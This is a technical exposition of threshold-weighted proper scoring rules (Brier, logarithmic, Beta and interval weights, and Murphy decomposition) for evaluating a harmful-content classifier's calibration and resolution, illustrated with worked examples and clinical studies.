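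A classifier may serve several operators with different costs, and a single operator may not know its cost ratio exactly. An evaluator can allow for both by adding up the losses over a range of thresholds. Let ℓ(p, y; c) be the loss on one message: c for a false alarm, 1 − c for a miss and 0 for a correct decision. With a weight w(c) on each threshold, the score is

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ ℓ(p, y; c) w(c) dc.

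A harmful message with score p is a miss for every operator whose threshold is above p. A harmless one is a false alarm for every operator whose threshold is below p. If w(c) = 2 at every threshold, the penalties are

harmful: ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

harmless: ∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

An operator can read the Brier score as twice the average loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with equal weight on each.

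Papers put the factor of two in different places. Zhu and colleagues leave it out and call half the mean squared error the Brier score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, build it into the loss, so a false alarm costs 2c and a miss costs 2(1 − c). Flores and colleagues omit it when stating their theorem but include it in the proof. In the formulas below, the costs remain c and 1 − c and the weights integrate to 2, so equal weights always give the full Brier score. Only the logarithmic score's weights do not integrate to 2, because their integral is infinite.

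Equal weights are a poor match for a safety classifier. Half the weight falls on thresholds above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% falls on thresholds below 0.01. A and B lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.005 and 0.03, where a miss is as bad as 32 to 199 false alarms. That range has 2.5% of the weight. A and C lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.64 and 0.95, where a false alarm is as bad as about 2 to 19 misses. Few operators would weigh the errors that way, but the range has 31% of the weight. This is the main reason the Brier score penalizes C's error so much more than B's.

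Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the loss against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy curve. If one classifier's curve is below another's at every threshold, that classifier scores better under every proper scoring rule, whatever the weights. A's curve is never above B's or C's. The ranking of B and C depends on the weights, since each has the lower loss over some range of thresholds.

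The logarithmic score has the weight w(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)]. For a harmful message, the integral of (1 − c)/[c(1 − c)] = 1/c from p to 1 is −ln p, which is the logarithmic penalty. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, the area between two cost curves, weighted this way, matched the difference in logarithmic score to four decimal places. The score gives thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 about as much weight as thresholds between 0.01 and 0.09, so it is much more sensitive to small probabilities than the Brier score is.

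But the logarithmic score is equally sensitive near 1, where a safety operator has little use for that sensitivity, and its weights grow without limit at both ends. One harmful message with a score of exactly zero makes the average infinite. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues reproduce, the Korean Space Weather Agency received an infinite logarithmic score because of this kind of error, even though its Brier score was better than Trinity College Dublin's. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because using it means judging such errors unforgivable. For a guard, the objection applies mainly to scores that software has rounded to zero.

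Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical conditions and terms that don't depend on the forecast, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of losses at single thresholds. Conversely, any such sum with non-negative weights is proper, because forecasting the true probability leads to the decision with the lowest expected cost at every threshold. Anyone who picks a proper score therefore also implicitly picks a set of weights on cost ratios. These weights are w(c) = −e″(c), the negative second derivative of the entropy e(r) from the Murphy decomposition. For the Brier score, e(r) = r(1 − r), so the weight is 2 at every threshold.

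Class weighting cannot take this form. At threshold c, it penalizes a miss by w₁(1 − c) and a false alarm by w₀c, but the decision still changes at c. With weights of 99 and 1, for example, the penalties at a threshold of 0.5 are 49.5 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. An operator with those penalties should set the threshold at 0.01. Because the class-weighted score keeps it at 0.5, the only way to get the decision with the lower expected penalty is to inflate p. Zhu and colleagues reject class weights for this reason, and add that a mismatch with the decision makes the weights hard to choose or interpret.

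### Putting the weight on low thresholds

Zhu and colleagues take their weights from the Beta distribution, whose density f(c) is proportional to cᵃ⁻¹(1 − c)ᵇ⁻¹. With w(c) = 2f(c), the penalty is 2∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)f(c) dc for a harmful message and 2∫₀ᵖ c f(c) dc for a harmless one. Setting a = b = 1 gives the Brier score. Setting (a, b) to (2, 8) or (3, 15) puts the peak at a threshold of 1/8, where a miss counts as much as seven false alarms, but (3, 15) concentrates the weight more tightly around that threshold. The spread can represent real differences between the people the decisions affect, or doubt about the right cost ratio.

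Beta(2, 8) weights peak at 1/8, which is still high for an operator with a cost ratio of 99, but they are enough to reverse the ranking of B and C. Under the Brier score, C's error raises the score above A's by 17 times as much as B's error does. Under the Beta(2, 8) weights, B's error raises it by about 33 times as much as C's.

Flores and colleagues prefer equal weights on an interval from a to b and no weight outside it, because practitioners find it easier to name the highest and lowest plausible thresholds than to describe a whole distribution. The score then needs no integration. Let clip(p) be p itself inside the interval, a for any score below it and b for any score above it. With w(c) = 2/(b − a) inside the interval, the score is

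S = {mean of [y − clip(p)]² − mean of [y − clip(y)]²} / (b − a).

The second mean is what a perfect classifier would get after clipping, so subtracting it gives a perfect classifier a score of zero. For thresholds from 0.005 to 0.05, or cost ratios from 199 down to 19, clipping changes A's scores from 0.001, 0.03 and 0.64 to 0.005, 0.03 and 0.05. The first mean is then 0.0093175 and the second is 0.0090498. Their difference, divided by the threshold range's width of 0.045, is 0.00595.

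| Score (lower is better) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00582 | 0.00588 | 0.00678 | 0.0614 |
| Class-weighted, 99 to 1 | 0.424 | 0.437 | 0.345 | 0.150 |
| Beta(2, 8) weights | 0.007146 | 0.007194 | 0.007147 | 0.0570 |
| Interval from 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.00595 | 0.00720 | 0.00595 | 0.0545 |
| Cost at threshold 0.01, in false alarms | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 9,900 |

A has or ties for the best score in every row except the class-weighted one, where D is best. D is last in every other row. Scores can be compared only within a row, because each row weights the thresholds differently.

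Flores and colleagues tested the interval score against a well-known criticism of the Brier score. In 2017, Assel and colleagues simulated several diagnostic tests for a condition that 20% of patients have, and argued that the Brier score ranked the tests badly for clinical use. In the reproduced simulation, a highly sensitive test has a Brier score of 0.41, about twice as bad as the 0.20 for assuming that every patient is healthy, yet it has the highest net benefit at a threshold of 5%. It also has the best interval score over thresholds from 5% to 20%, at 0.12 against 0.35 for assuming that every patient is healthy. The criticism therefore holds when all thresholds are weighted equally, and changing the weights resolves it.

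The choice can also change which model a developer keeps. In a second example, on breast cancer risk, Flores and colleagues adapted one model to a treatment threshold of 2%. Its Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the standard models' 0.0263. But it had the best interval score, 0.000545 against 0.000662, over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, which cover the treatment guidelines.

### When the score is strictly proper

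The interval score gives A and C the same result, although C overstates the risk in its top group by 31 percentage points. Both 0.64 and 0.95 are above every threshold in the interval, so clipping turns them into the same number. Flores and colleagues prove that the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper.

A threshold-weighted score is strictly proper if and only if the weight is positive almost everywhere between 0 and 1, so that no interval of thresholds has zero weight. A stated probability p and a true risk r lead to different decisions only at thresholds between them, so the error adds to the expected score only if those thresholds have some weight. The extreme case is a score that puts all its weight on a single threshold, as accuracy does at 0.5.

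Beta densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the scores that Zhu and colleagues propose are strictly proper. In practice, strict propriety can make little difference. With Beta(2, 8) weights, C's score is worse than A's by only 0.0000014, which random variation in any realistic test set would hide. If an operator's cost threshold is certain to stay inside the interval, A and C should tie because they lead to the same decisions. But a tie is wrong if the cost ratio may later move outside the interval, or if anyone will use the classifiers' scores for another purpose, such as deciding which flagged messages a person should review first.

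### Asymmetric rules and misclassification penalties

Two other kinds of score resemble cost weighting but serve different purposes. *Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) introduced a family of asymmetric scoring rules. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is one half. Someone who forecasts rain in a desert therefore gets good scores without much skill. Winkler's rules move this worst point to a baseline probability, such as the local frequency of rain, which makes scores from different places easier to compare. Winkler applied a quadratic version to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. For a safety classifier, the baseline could be the prevalence of harmful messages. The rules are proper and treat errors above and below the baseline differently, but a baseline of 1% would reflect how rare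 harmful messages are, not how serious a miss is.

The other kind adds a fixed penalty whenever the class given the highest probability is wrong. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, studies this for classifiers with several classes, where a wrong classification can get a better Brier score than a correct one. In one three-class example, a correct classification scores 0.653, while a near-tie with the wrong class slightly ahead scores 0.520. A large enough penalty prevents this, and Ahmadian proves that the penalized score remains strictly proper if a fixed rule breaks ties. With only two classes, the penalty isn't necessary because the squared error is always below 0.25 for a correct classification and above it for a wrong one.

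For a harmful-or-harmless classifier, the penalty amounts to extra weight on the single threshold of 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. An operator with a cost ratio of 99 would want the extra weight at 0.01 instead. To keep the score proper, the penalty for a miss would then have to be 99 times the penalty for a false alarm. If the two penalties were equal, the expected penalty on the middle group would be 0.97 for flagging and 0.03 for passing, and a developer could improve the expected score by pushing the group's probability below 0.01.

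## What cost weights do to the calibration and resolution terms

A threshold-weighted score is proper, so it splits into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty, but the weights change what these terms measure. Miscalibration is no longer a squared distance between probabilities, as it is under the Brier score, but the cost of the wrong decisions operators make when they trust the classifier's probabilities. A large error in a probability may cause no wrong decisions.

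### Deriving the weighted terms

Take a score group in which a share r of the messages is harmful, and an operator with cost threshold c, for whom a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Flagging the group costs c(1 − r) per message on average, and passing it costs (1 − c)r. The difference is

c(1 − r) − (1 − c)r = c − r.

The wrong decision therefore costs |r − c| more than the right one. The operator doesn't know r, however, and flags the group when the stated probability p is above c. That decision is wrong only if c lies between p and r. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, prove this as a lemma and then add up the extra cost over all thresholds, using the weights w(c):

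d(p, r) = ∫ |r − c| w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds between p and r.

This integral takes the place of (p − r)². A wrong decision adds more to it when r is far from the threshold.

The entropy changes in the same way. The lowest cost an operator can achieve on a group with harmful share r is the smaller of c(1 − r) and (1 − c)r, so

e(r) = ∫₀¹ min{c(1 − r), (1 − c)r} w(c) dc.

Putting both into the general decomposition gives

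weighted score = E[d(p, r)] − E[d(π, r)] + e(π).

The miscalibration term is what operators lose by acting on p instead of r. The resolution term is what they would lose by acting on the prevalence π instead of r, and the uncertainty term is the loss from acting on π alone.

A constant weight of 2 should return Murphy's terms, and it does. If p is below r, the distance is

∫ₚʳ 2(r − c) dc = (r − p)²,

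and the calculation for p above r gives the same result. Replacing p with π gives (π − r)² for the resolution term. The uncertainty term is

∫₀^π 2c(1 − π) dc + ∫_π¹ 2(1 − c)π dc = π²(1 − π) + π(1 − π)² = π(1 − π).

For other weights, Reid and Williamson expand the distance as a series whose leading term is ½w(r)(p − r)². So when errors are small, the weighted miscalibration term is roughly the Brier term with each group's contribution multiplied by half the weight at its true rate. The approximation is poor if the weight changes much between p and r. Under Beta(2, 8) weights, it gives about twice the correct value for B's middle group, where the guard outputs 0.005 and the true rate is 0.03, because those weights rise steeply from zero.

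### What stays the same under every weight

A calibrated classifier has zero weighted miscalibration whatever the weights. If p = r in every group, no thresholds lie between p and r, so the integral is zero.

The guarantee extends beyond flagging and passing to decisions with any number of actions, such as whether a guard should pass a message, send it to a reviewer or block it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves that someone who knows only a calibrated probability can do no better than to act as if it were correct. Conversely, if trusting the probabilities is the best policy for every decision, the classifier is calibrated. The proof of the converse needs only one decision, in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses its squared distance from the outcome. The extra loss from trusting p in that decision, compared with the best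 policy, is the Brier miscalibration term, which is zero only for a calibrated classifier.

One-to-one relabelling still changes only the miscalibration term, as under any proper score, because the groups stay the same and p doesn't appear in the other two terms.

Merging groups can't raise weighted resolution. Bröcker shows that when groups with harmful shares r are merged into one with share m, resolution falls by E[d(m, r)], which is never negative. With threshold weights, it falls only if the merger moves messages across a threshold that has weight.

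### How the miscalibration term changes

The example traffic shows how much the weights matter. Put all the weight on a threshold of 0.01 and count costs in false alarms per 10,000 messages. An error that changes the decision on a group of n messages then costs

n × |r − 0.01| / 0.01.

B assigns 0.005 to the 900 messages in the middle group, where the true rate is 0.03. The threshold of 0.01 lies between the two, so the error has a cost of 900 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1,800. C assigns 0.95 to the top group, where the true rate is 0.64, but both numbers are far above the threshold, so this error has no cost. C's miscalibration is 17 times B's under the Brier score, but at this threshold all of the miscalibration is B's.

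The direction of an error matters as well as its size. The Brier term penalizes an overstatement and an understatement of 0.025 equally, but overstating the risk of the middle group by any amount adds no cost for this operator, who flags the group anyway. For the bottom group, overstatement is the error that can raise the cost. D, the classifier with the inflated scores that class weighting rewards, scores that group 0.09 instead of 0.001. The operator then flags 9,000 messages that it should pass, at an extra cost of 9,000 × 0.009 / 0.01 = 8,100.

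The choice of score also affects the measured miscalibration of real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues decomposed four sets of solar flare forecasts under several scores. Under the Brier score, miscalibration was 0.014 for the Belgian forecasts and 0.034 for Trinity College Dublin's. Under the misclassification rate, which puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5, the two were nearly equal at 0.038 and 0.042. Only the score changed, so a miscalibration figure means little unless the evaluator also states the weights.

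### How the resolution term changes

Classifiers E and F, two coarser versions of A, show what happens to resolution. Classifier E merges the bottom two groups, as in the earlier relabelling example, and scores them at 0.0036. Classifier F merges the top two groups, so it scores 9,000 messages at 0.001 and 1,000 at 0.091. Both assign each group its true rate, so both are perfectly calibrated.

| Classifier | Brier miscalibration | Brier resolution | Brier score | Miscalibration at 0.01 | Resolution at 0.01 | Total cost at 0.01 |
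|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00408 | 0.00582 | 0 | 8,100 | 1,800 |
| B | 0.000056 | 0.00408 | 0.00588 | 1,800 | 8,100 | 3,600 |
| C | 0.00096 | 0.00408 | 0.00678 | 0 | 8,100 | 1,800 |
| D | 0.0556 | 0.00408 | 0.0614 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 9,900 |
| E | 0 | 0.00401 | 0.00589 | 0 | 6,300 | 3,600 |
| F | 0 | 0.00073 | 0.00917 | 0 | 8,100 | 1,800 |

The uncertainty term is 0.0099 for the Brier score and 9,900 for the cost, so each total equals miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty.

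F loses 82% of A's Brier resolution but none of its resolution at 0.01. F's Brier score is close to the 0.0099 of a classifier that gives every message the same probability, yet F costs this operator no more than A does. The operator flags the same 1,000 messages with either classifier because 0.03, 0.64 and the merged rate of 0.091 are all above the threshold. E loses only 1.7% of A's Brier resolution but costs the operator twice as much as A.

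Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, explains why Brier resolution is such a poor guide here. For a classifier whose higher scores mean higher risk, Brier resolution is π(1 − π) times a weighted sum of the Youden indices of its cut-offs. A cut-off's Youden index is the share of harmful messages it flags minus the share of harmless ones it flags, and its weight is the increase in true risk across it.

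A has two useful cut-offs. Flagging the top two groups catches 91% of the harmful messages and 9.2% of the harmless ones, for an index of 0.818. Flagging only the top group gives 0.636. The true risk rises by 0.029 across the lower cut-off and by 0.61 across the higher one, so

Brier resolution = 0.0099 × (0.029 × 0.818 + 0.61 × 0.636) = 0.00408.

The lower cut-off, which an operator with a cost ratio of 99 uses, accounts for only about 6% of the total. At a threshold of 0.01, which happens to equal the prevalence, the weighted resolution is 9,900 times the index of the cut-off in use. That gives 8,100 for A and F, and 6,300 for E, whose only option short of flagging everything is to flag the top group.

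Bröcker thought it plausible, but did not prove, that the ranking of two forecasters would depend on the score when neither could imitate the other. E and F show that it can. E can't separate the bottom group from the middle one, and F can't separate the middle group from the top one. Both are calibrated, so their scores differ only in resolution. E ranks first under the Brier score, but F ranks first under the cost at 0.01. F stays ahead when the weight is spread evenly from 0.005 to 0.05, but by less, with 0.00675 against 0.00720.

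### The same cost, but a different repair

B and E both have a total cost of 3,600, which is 1,800 more than A's. The totals alone don't show an operator that B and E need different treatment. All of B's extra cost is miscalibration, so an engineer can remove it by changing 0.005 to 0.03. E has no miscalibration, but its scores don't separate the middle group from the bottom one, and relabelling them can't add that information.

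*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating the scores and then applying the cost threshold gives the best decisions possible from the scores alone. If higher scores always mean higher risk, moving the threshold instead works equally well and takes the same labelled data. Recalibration also works when higher scores sometimes mean lower risk.

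The weighted miscalibration term is therefore the amount that perfect recalibration would save. Unlike the Brier term, it has a practical meaning, because an operator can compare 1,800 false alarms with the price of labelling enough messages to recalibrate. Flores and colleagues point out that evaluators often report AUC alongside ECE, with no principled way to combine them. The weighted terms put calibration and detection in the same units, so a retrained guard that gains 500 in resolution and loses 300 through worse calibration is 200 better as it stands, and 500 better once an engineer recalibrates it.

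The loss that remains after recalibration is harder to diagnose. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call one part of it the grouping loss, which arises when a classifier gives the same score to messages with different true risks. They measure it by the variance of the true risks within a score and prove a lower bound on its cost. If A's rates are the true risks, the bound for E's merged group guarantees a cost of at least 46 false alarms, but the actual cost is 1,800. The bound is correct, but the same variance can be harmless or add a large cost, depending on which side of the threshold the messages' true risks fall.

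An evaluator who had only E's scores also wouldn't know that the 1,800 was avoidable. E's terms show that it is calibrated and has a resolution of 6,300, but not that A could reach 8,100. To find that out, the evaluator would need either a better classifier for comparison or an estimate of the grouping loss from other features of the messages. In experiments on language tasks, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that such estimates could be used to identify when further training improved decisions more than recalibration alone.

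### Simulations by Zhu and colleagues

The contrasts are stark in the example traffic because it has three groups and one threshold. Zhu and colleagues found similar contrasts with continuous scores and weights spread over many thresholds. They simulated a million cases for each comparison, half of them positive. They leave out the factor of two, so their figures are half what the convention above would give.

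Their first comparison, Set A, concerns resolution. Each model uses one measurement, which averages 0 among negative cases, with a standard deviation of 1. Among positive cases, Model 1's measurement averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and Model 2's averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues turned each measurement into the exact probability of a positive case, so both models are calibrated. The two models have the same AUC (0.831) and the same Brier resolution (0.046). Under Beta(2, 5) weights, which favour low thresholds, Model 1's resolution falls to 0.036 and Model 2's rises to 0.059.

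The two models tie under the Brier score because rescaling the measurement and exchanging positive and negative cases turns one into the other. Model 2 therefore does as well at a threshold of 0.2 as Model 1 does at 0.8, and equal weights give them the same score. Beta(5, 2) weights, which favour high thresholds, would exactly reverse the result. Neither model is better at detection in general, so the choice between them depends on the cost ratio.

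In Set B, which concerns miscalibration, Zhu and colleagues distorted a calibrated model in two ways. The first version raises high risks by adding 1 to the log-odds whenever the true risk is at least 0.5, so a risk of 0.6 becomes 0.80. The second lowers low risks by subtracting 1 whenever the true risk is below 0.5, so 0.4 becomes 0.20. By symmetry, the Brier miscalibration is 0.0072 for both. Under Beta(2, 5) weights, it is 0.0009 for the first and 0.0158 for the second, more than 17 times as much. Beta(4, 8) weights widen the gap, giving 0.0006 and 0.0168.

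Both distortions are one-to-one, so the calibrated model and its two distorted versions have the same resolution under each set of weights, as the proof implies. That resolution is 0.0250 for the Brier score, 0.0257 for Beta(2, 5) and 0.0345 for Beta(4, 8). Under any one set of weights, the differences between their scores come entirely from calibration.

### Better calibration against better discrimination

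Zhu and colleagues also compared models that were better on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. They used 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men in a study of active surveillance for prostate cancer. The models estimate the risk that the next biopsy will find high-grade cancer, and a man whose risk is low enough can skip it. Zhu and colleagues assumed that missing a progressing cancer is about seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so the risk threshold for doing a biopsy is 1/8.

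They fitted one model to the real biopsy results. For the second model, they simulated errors in 15% of the positive and 15% of the negative results, as if the data came from less accurate clinics, and added a simulated predictor that was informative about the true result. The second model discriminated better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.76, but it overstated risk. The observed rate of high-grade cancer was 73% of its average prediction.

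The unweighted Brier score was slightly lower for the better-calibrated model, at 0.076 against 0.078, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With Beta(2, 8) weights the difference was clear, at 0.088 against 0.096. Net benefit at a threshold of 1/8, measured against giving every patient a biopsy, also differed clearly, at 0.16 for the better-calibrated model and 0.037 for the other.

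The simulated errors explain why the rival did so badly. If 15% of positive results and 15% of negative results are flipped, a model that learns them perfectly predicts a risk of 0.15 + 0.7r for a patient whose true risk is r. This is always at least 0.15, so every patient would be above the 1/8 threshold for a biopsy, however low the true risk. The fitted model follows this formula only approximately, but its low net benefit suggests that it spared few men a biopsy.

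Zhu and colleagues conclude that calibration in the relevant range can outweigh good discrimination. This holds for the two models as they stand, but the distortion is a one-to-one function of the true risk, so an analyst could largely undo it by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.7. The rival would then probably be the better model, since it has an informative predictor that the other lacks. A weighted total is therefore enough for choosing between two guards unless the operator has time to recalibrate them, in which case the operator should compare their weighted resolution.

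### Errors outside the weighted range

Ignoring C's error is safe only while the operator's threshold stays well below 0.64. Suppose the same company later uses C to suspend accounts automatically, and counts one wrongful suspension as four failures to suspend. The threshold for suspension is then 0.8. C states 0.95 for the top group, so the company suspends all 100 senders, 36 of them wrongly, which counts as 144 failures to suspend. If C had stated the true rate of 0.64, the company would have suspended none of them, resulting in 64 failures to suspend. An evaluation at a threshold of 0.01 would not have revealed this problem.

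Smaller changes can have the same effect. A guard that assigns the middle group a probability of 0.02 has no miscalibration cost at a ratio of 99, because both 0.02 and the true rate of 0.03 are above the threshold of 0.01. If the operator lowers the ratio to 39, the threshold rises to 0.025, which is between the two rates. The operator now passes the group, which costs 180 more than flagging it.

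Narrow weights also hide lost resolution, which recalibration can't restore. At a cost ratio of 99, F has the same cost as A, the best classifier. At a ratio of 10, A flags only the top group, at a cost of 396. F can't flag the top group without also flagging the middle one, so its cost is 999. That makes F almost worthless, since passing every message would cost 1,000. The 82% fall in F's Brier resolution was good reason to expect a loss like this.

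Widening the range of thresholds reduces the risk, but it also includes irrelevant ones again. In the breast cancer example from Flores and colleagues, the model adapted to a 2% treatment threshold kept its lead when they moved the ends of the interval moderately. It lost that lead as the interval grew towards the full range from 0 to 1, because it does badly at high thresholds that no treatment guideline uses.

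### What to report beside the weighted term

The simplest safeguard is to report the unweighted Brier miscalibration as well, which Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend as a general measure of calibration. It is positive for any miscalibrated classifier, so it would reveal C's error. But it gives only a weak guarantee about costs. Gopalan and Hu give limits on the loss from trusting a classifier's probabilities in any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. One limit is twice the square root of the Brier miscalibration. For B, that is 2 × √0.000056, or 0.015 per message. If a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 1/99, this is equivalent to 14,850 false alarms per 10,000 messages. Flagging everything would produce only 9,900, so even a miscalibration this small gives the operator no useful guarantee.

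The average absolute gap between p and r does better. Gopalan and Hu show that nobody can lose more than twice this gap, which is 0.00225 for B. The limit is 4,455 false alarms for B, where the actual loss is 1,800, and 6,138 for C, where the actual loss is zero. These limits hold at every threshold, so they still apply if the operator's costs change, but they are too loose to show whether recalibration is worthwhile.

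A more direct approach would be to report the largest loss over all possible decisions. This is easy for a classifier with three scores but hard for one with continuous scores. Tankala (2025) reports in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that no efficient method can even roughly approximate the worst case from a classifier's predictions and labels alone. The problem becomes manageable if the possible corrections are restricted to a structured family and thresholds on those corrections are efficiently learnable. In that case, one recalibration can do about as well as the best in the family under every proper score at once. An engineer can therefore recalibrate a guard well without knowing the cost ratio, but needs the weights to decide whether recalibrating is worthwhile.

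Plotting loss at each threshold avoids having to choose between a single threshold and a score that combines them all. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing this plot, called a Murphy curve, together with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed rate r against the stated probability p. The gap between a classifier's Murphy curve and that of its recalibrated version is its miscalibration at each threshold c. For B, the gap is 0.09 × (0.03 − c) between 0.005 and 0.03, and zero elsewhere. For C, it is 0.01 × (c − 0.64) between 0.64 and 0.95. Twice the area of each gap is the classifier's Brier miscalibration. At a threshold of 0.01, B's gap is 0.0018 per message, which corresponds to 1,800 false alarms. An operator can read off the loss from miscalibration at the current threshold and see how far the threshold could move before other calibration errors affected the loss.

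On a reliability diagram with axes from 0 to 1, B's error spans only 2.5% of the width and is easy to overlook beside C's, which spans 31%. Plotting log-odds spreads out the low probabilities, so that B's error covers 1.8 units and C's covers 2.4, and a reader can see both.

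## Choosing weights that match the cost of missed harms

Before computing a weighted score, an operator has to decide which cost ratios matter and how much weight to give each. Suppose the team running a guard agrees only that a miss is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Its cost thresholds then run from 0.091 down to 0.001. The team could pick one ratio from the middle, spread the weight evenly over the thresholds, spread it evenly over their log-odds, or use a Beta distribution.

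### Four ways to weight one range

A single cost ratio is right if the team knows its costs and expects them not to change. An even spread over thresholds gives the step from 0.08 to 0.09 the same weight as the step from 0.01 to 0.02, although the first covers ratios from 10 to 11.5 and the second covers ratios from 49 to 99. An even spread over log-odds gives every doubling of the ratio the same weight, so the range from 10 to 20 gets as much as the range from 500 to 1,000. With a Beta distribution, the team has to choose a peak and a spread, and some weight always falls outside the range.

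The table shows the weight on each band of cost ratios. The last two columns give the average loss per 10,000 messages for classifiers E and F, where a false alarm has cost c and a miss has cost 1 − c. E cannot separate the bottom two groups of the example traffic, and F cannot separate the top two.

| Weights | Ratios below 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Above 1,000 | Loss of E | Loss of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
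| Single ratio of 100 | 0 | all at 100 | 0 | 0 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| Even over thresholds | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0 | 35.6 | 50.4 |
| Even over log-odds | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 31.6 | 27.4 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 80.6% | 19.1% | 0.3% | 0 | 36.0 | 73.4 |
| Beta(2, 100) | 0.1% | 73.5% | 26% | 0.5% | 35.3 | 26.6 |

E has the lower loss at ratios below about 32, and F has the lower loss above that. Spreading the weight evenly over thresholds puts half of it on ratios below 21, which favors E. Spreading it evenly over log-odds across the same range favors F. If one classifier had the lower loss at every ratio from 10 to 1,000, the team would not need to choose weights. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, likewise recommend a model that has the highest net benefit across a range of preferences.

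The statistician David Hand proposed Beta weights in 2009 and recommended Beta(2, 2), which peaks at a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score's equal weights put half their total on cost ratios between 1/3 and 3. Beta(2, 2) puts 69% there, so it suits a safety operator even less than the Brier score does. Zhu and colleagues kept the Beta family but moved the peak towards low thresholds.

Flores and colleagues prefer an interval because its ends are easier to name than a Beta distribution's spread. Some of them had already taken that view in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Flores and colleagues also object that the peak of a Beta distribution moves when the scale changes. Beta(2, 100) peaks at a threshold of 0.01, or a ratio of 99. Plotted over log-odds, the same distribution peaks at its mean, 2/102, or a ratio of 50, so when an expert says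 "about 100", it is unclear which peak they mean.

The objection is sound, but spreading weight evenly over an interval also depends on the scale, since weights that are even in probability are uneven in log-odds. Flores and colleagues provide a version for each scale. The log-odds version clips the scores in the same way and then applies the logarithmic penalty, and it seems the better default for costs that span powers of ten. Zhu and colleagues argue that the exact shape of the weighting is not critical, because Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) ranked their prostate cancer models the same way. However, those two distributions have the same peak, and most of their weight covers a much narrower band of cost ratios than 10 to 1,000.

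The team also has to say which cost it is unsure about. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the cost of a miss hardly changes across low thresholds, while the cost of a false alarm falls from 0.091 to 0.001. Flores and colleagues list a fixed cost of misses among their assumptions. A safety team may well have a fair idea of what a wrongly blocked message costs but little idea of how bad a miss could be. It can then fix the cost of a false alarm instead by dividing each loss by c, which expresses the loss in false alarms. Under the log-odds weights, this raises the share of the weight on cost ratios above 100 from 50% to 91%.

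A range of cost ratios is useful when a classifier will serve several operators, or when one operator will choose its ratio later. A team that must set one threshold before it knows its ratio should minimize its expected cost, which requires only the average ratio. If the cost of a false alarm is fixed and the ratio is spread evenly on a log scale from 10 to 1,000, the average is 215 and the threshold is 0.0046.

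### Evidence from medicine

The form of the weights makes little difference when the range of thresholds is narrow, as in the breast cancer example from Flores and colleagues. Doctors offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but they disagree about the threshold. An older standard is 1.66% (a cost ratio of about 59), the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3% (about 32), and 2% (about 49) is also common. The model adapted to the 2% threshold had the worst Brier score, but it beat its rivals by 18% on the interval score and by 20% with weights even over log-odds (0.0123 against 0.0153). The two results are close because the highest threshold is less than twice the lowest, which makes the two forms of weights almost the same. The adapted model also had a lower AUC than the better of two logistic models (0.591 against 0.606), so an evaluator using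 AUC or the Brier score would have rejected it.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) makes the case against using the Brier score for such choices. It simulates a disease that is fatal if missed and easy to treat. One test catches 95% of cases and clears 50% of healthy patients, while the other catches 50% and clears 95%. Doctors should prefer the first test, which has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5% (0.169 against 0.098). However, the second has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.14 against 0.41).

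Much of that gap is miscalibration, because scoring a yes-or-no test as a probability of 1 or 0 treats its results as certain. Assel and colleagues also scored each result using the actual share of patients with that result who had the disease, which is the recalibration step of the Murphy decomposition. This lowered the sensitive test's score from 0.41 to 0.139 and the specific test's from 0.14 to 0.117, so miscalibration accounted for 0.27 of the sensitive test's original score. The specific test still scored better because its Brier resolution is twice as large (0.043 against 0.021). The equal weights cause this remaining error in the ranking.

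They found a similar problem when comparing a model that overestimated risk with one that underestimated it. The first had a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.154, but a higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. Hoessly (2026) gives a simple example in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. But an operator with a cost ratio above 9 should flag the case, and would do so only with the forecast of 25%.

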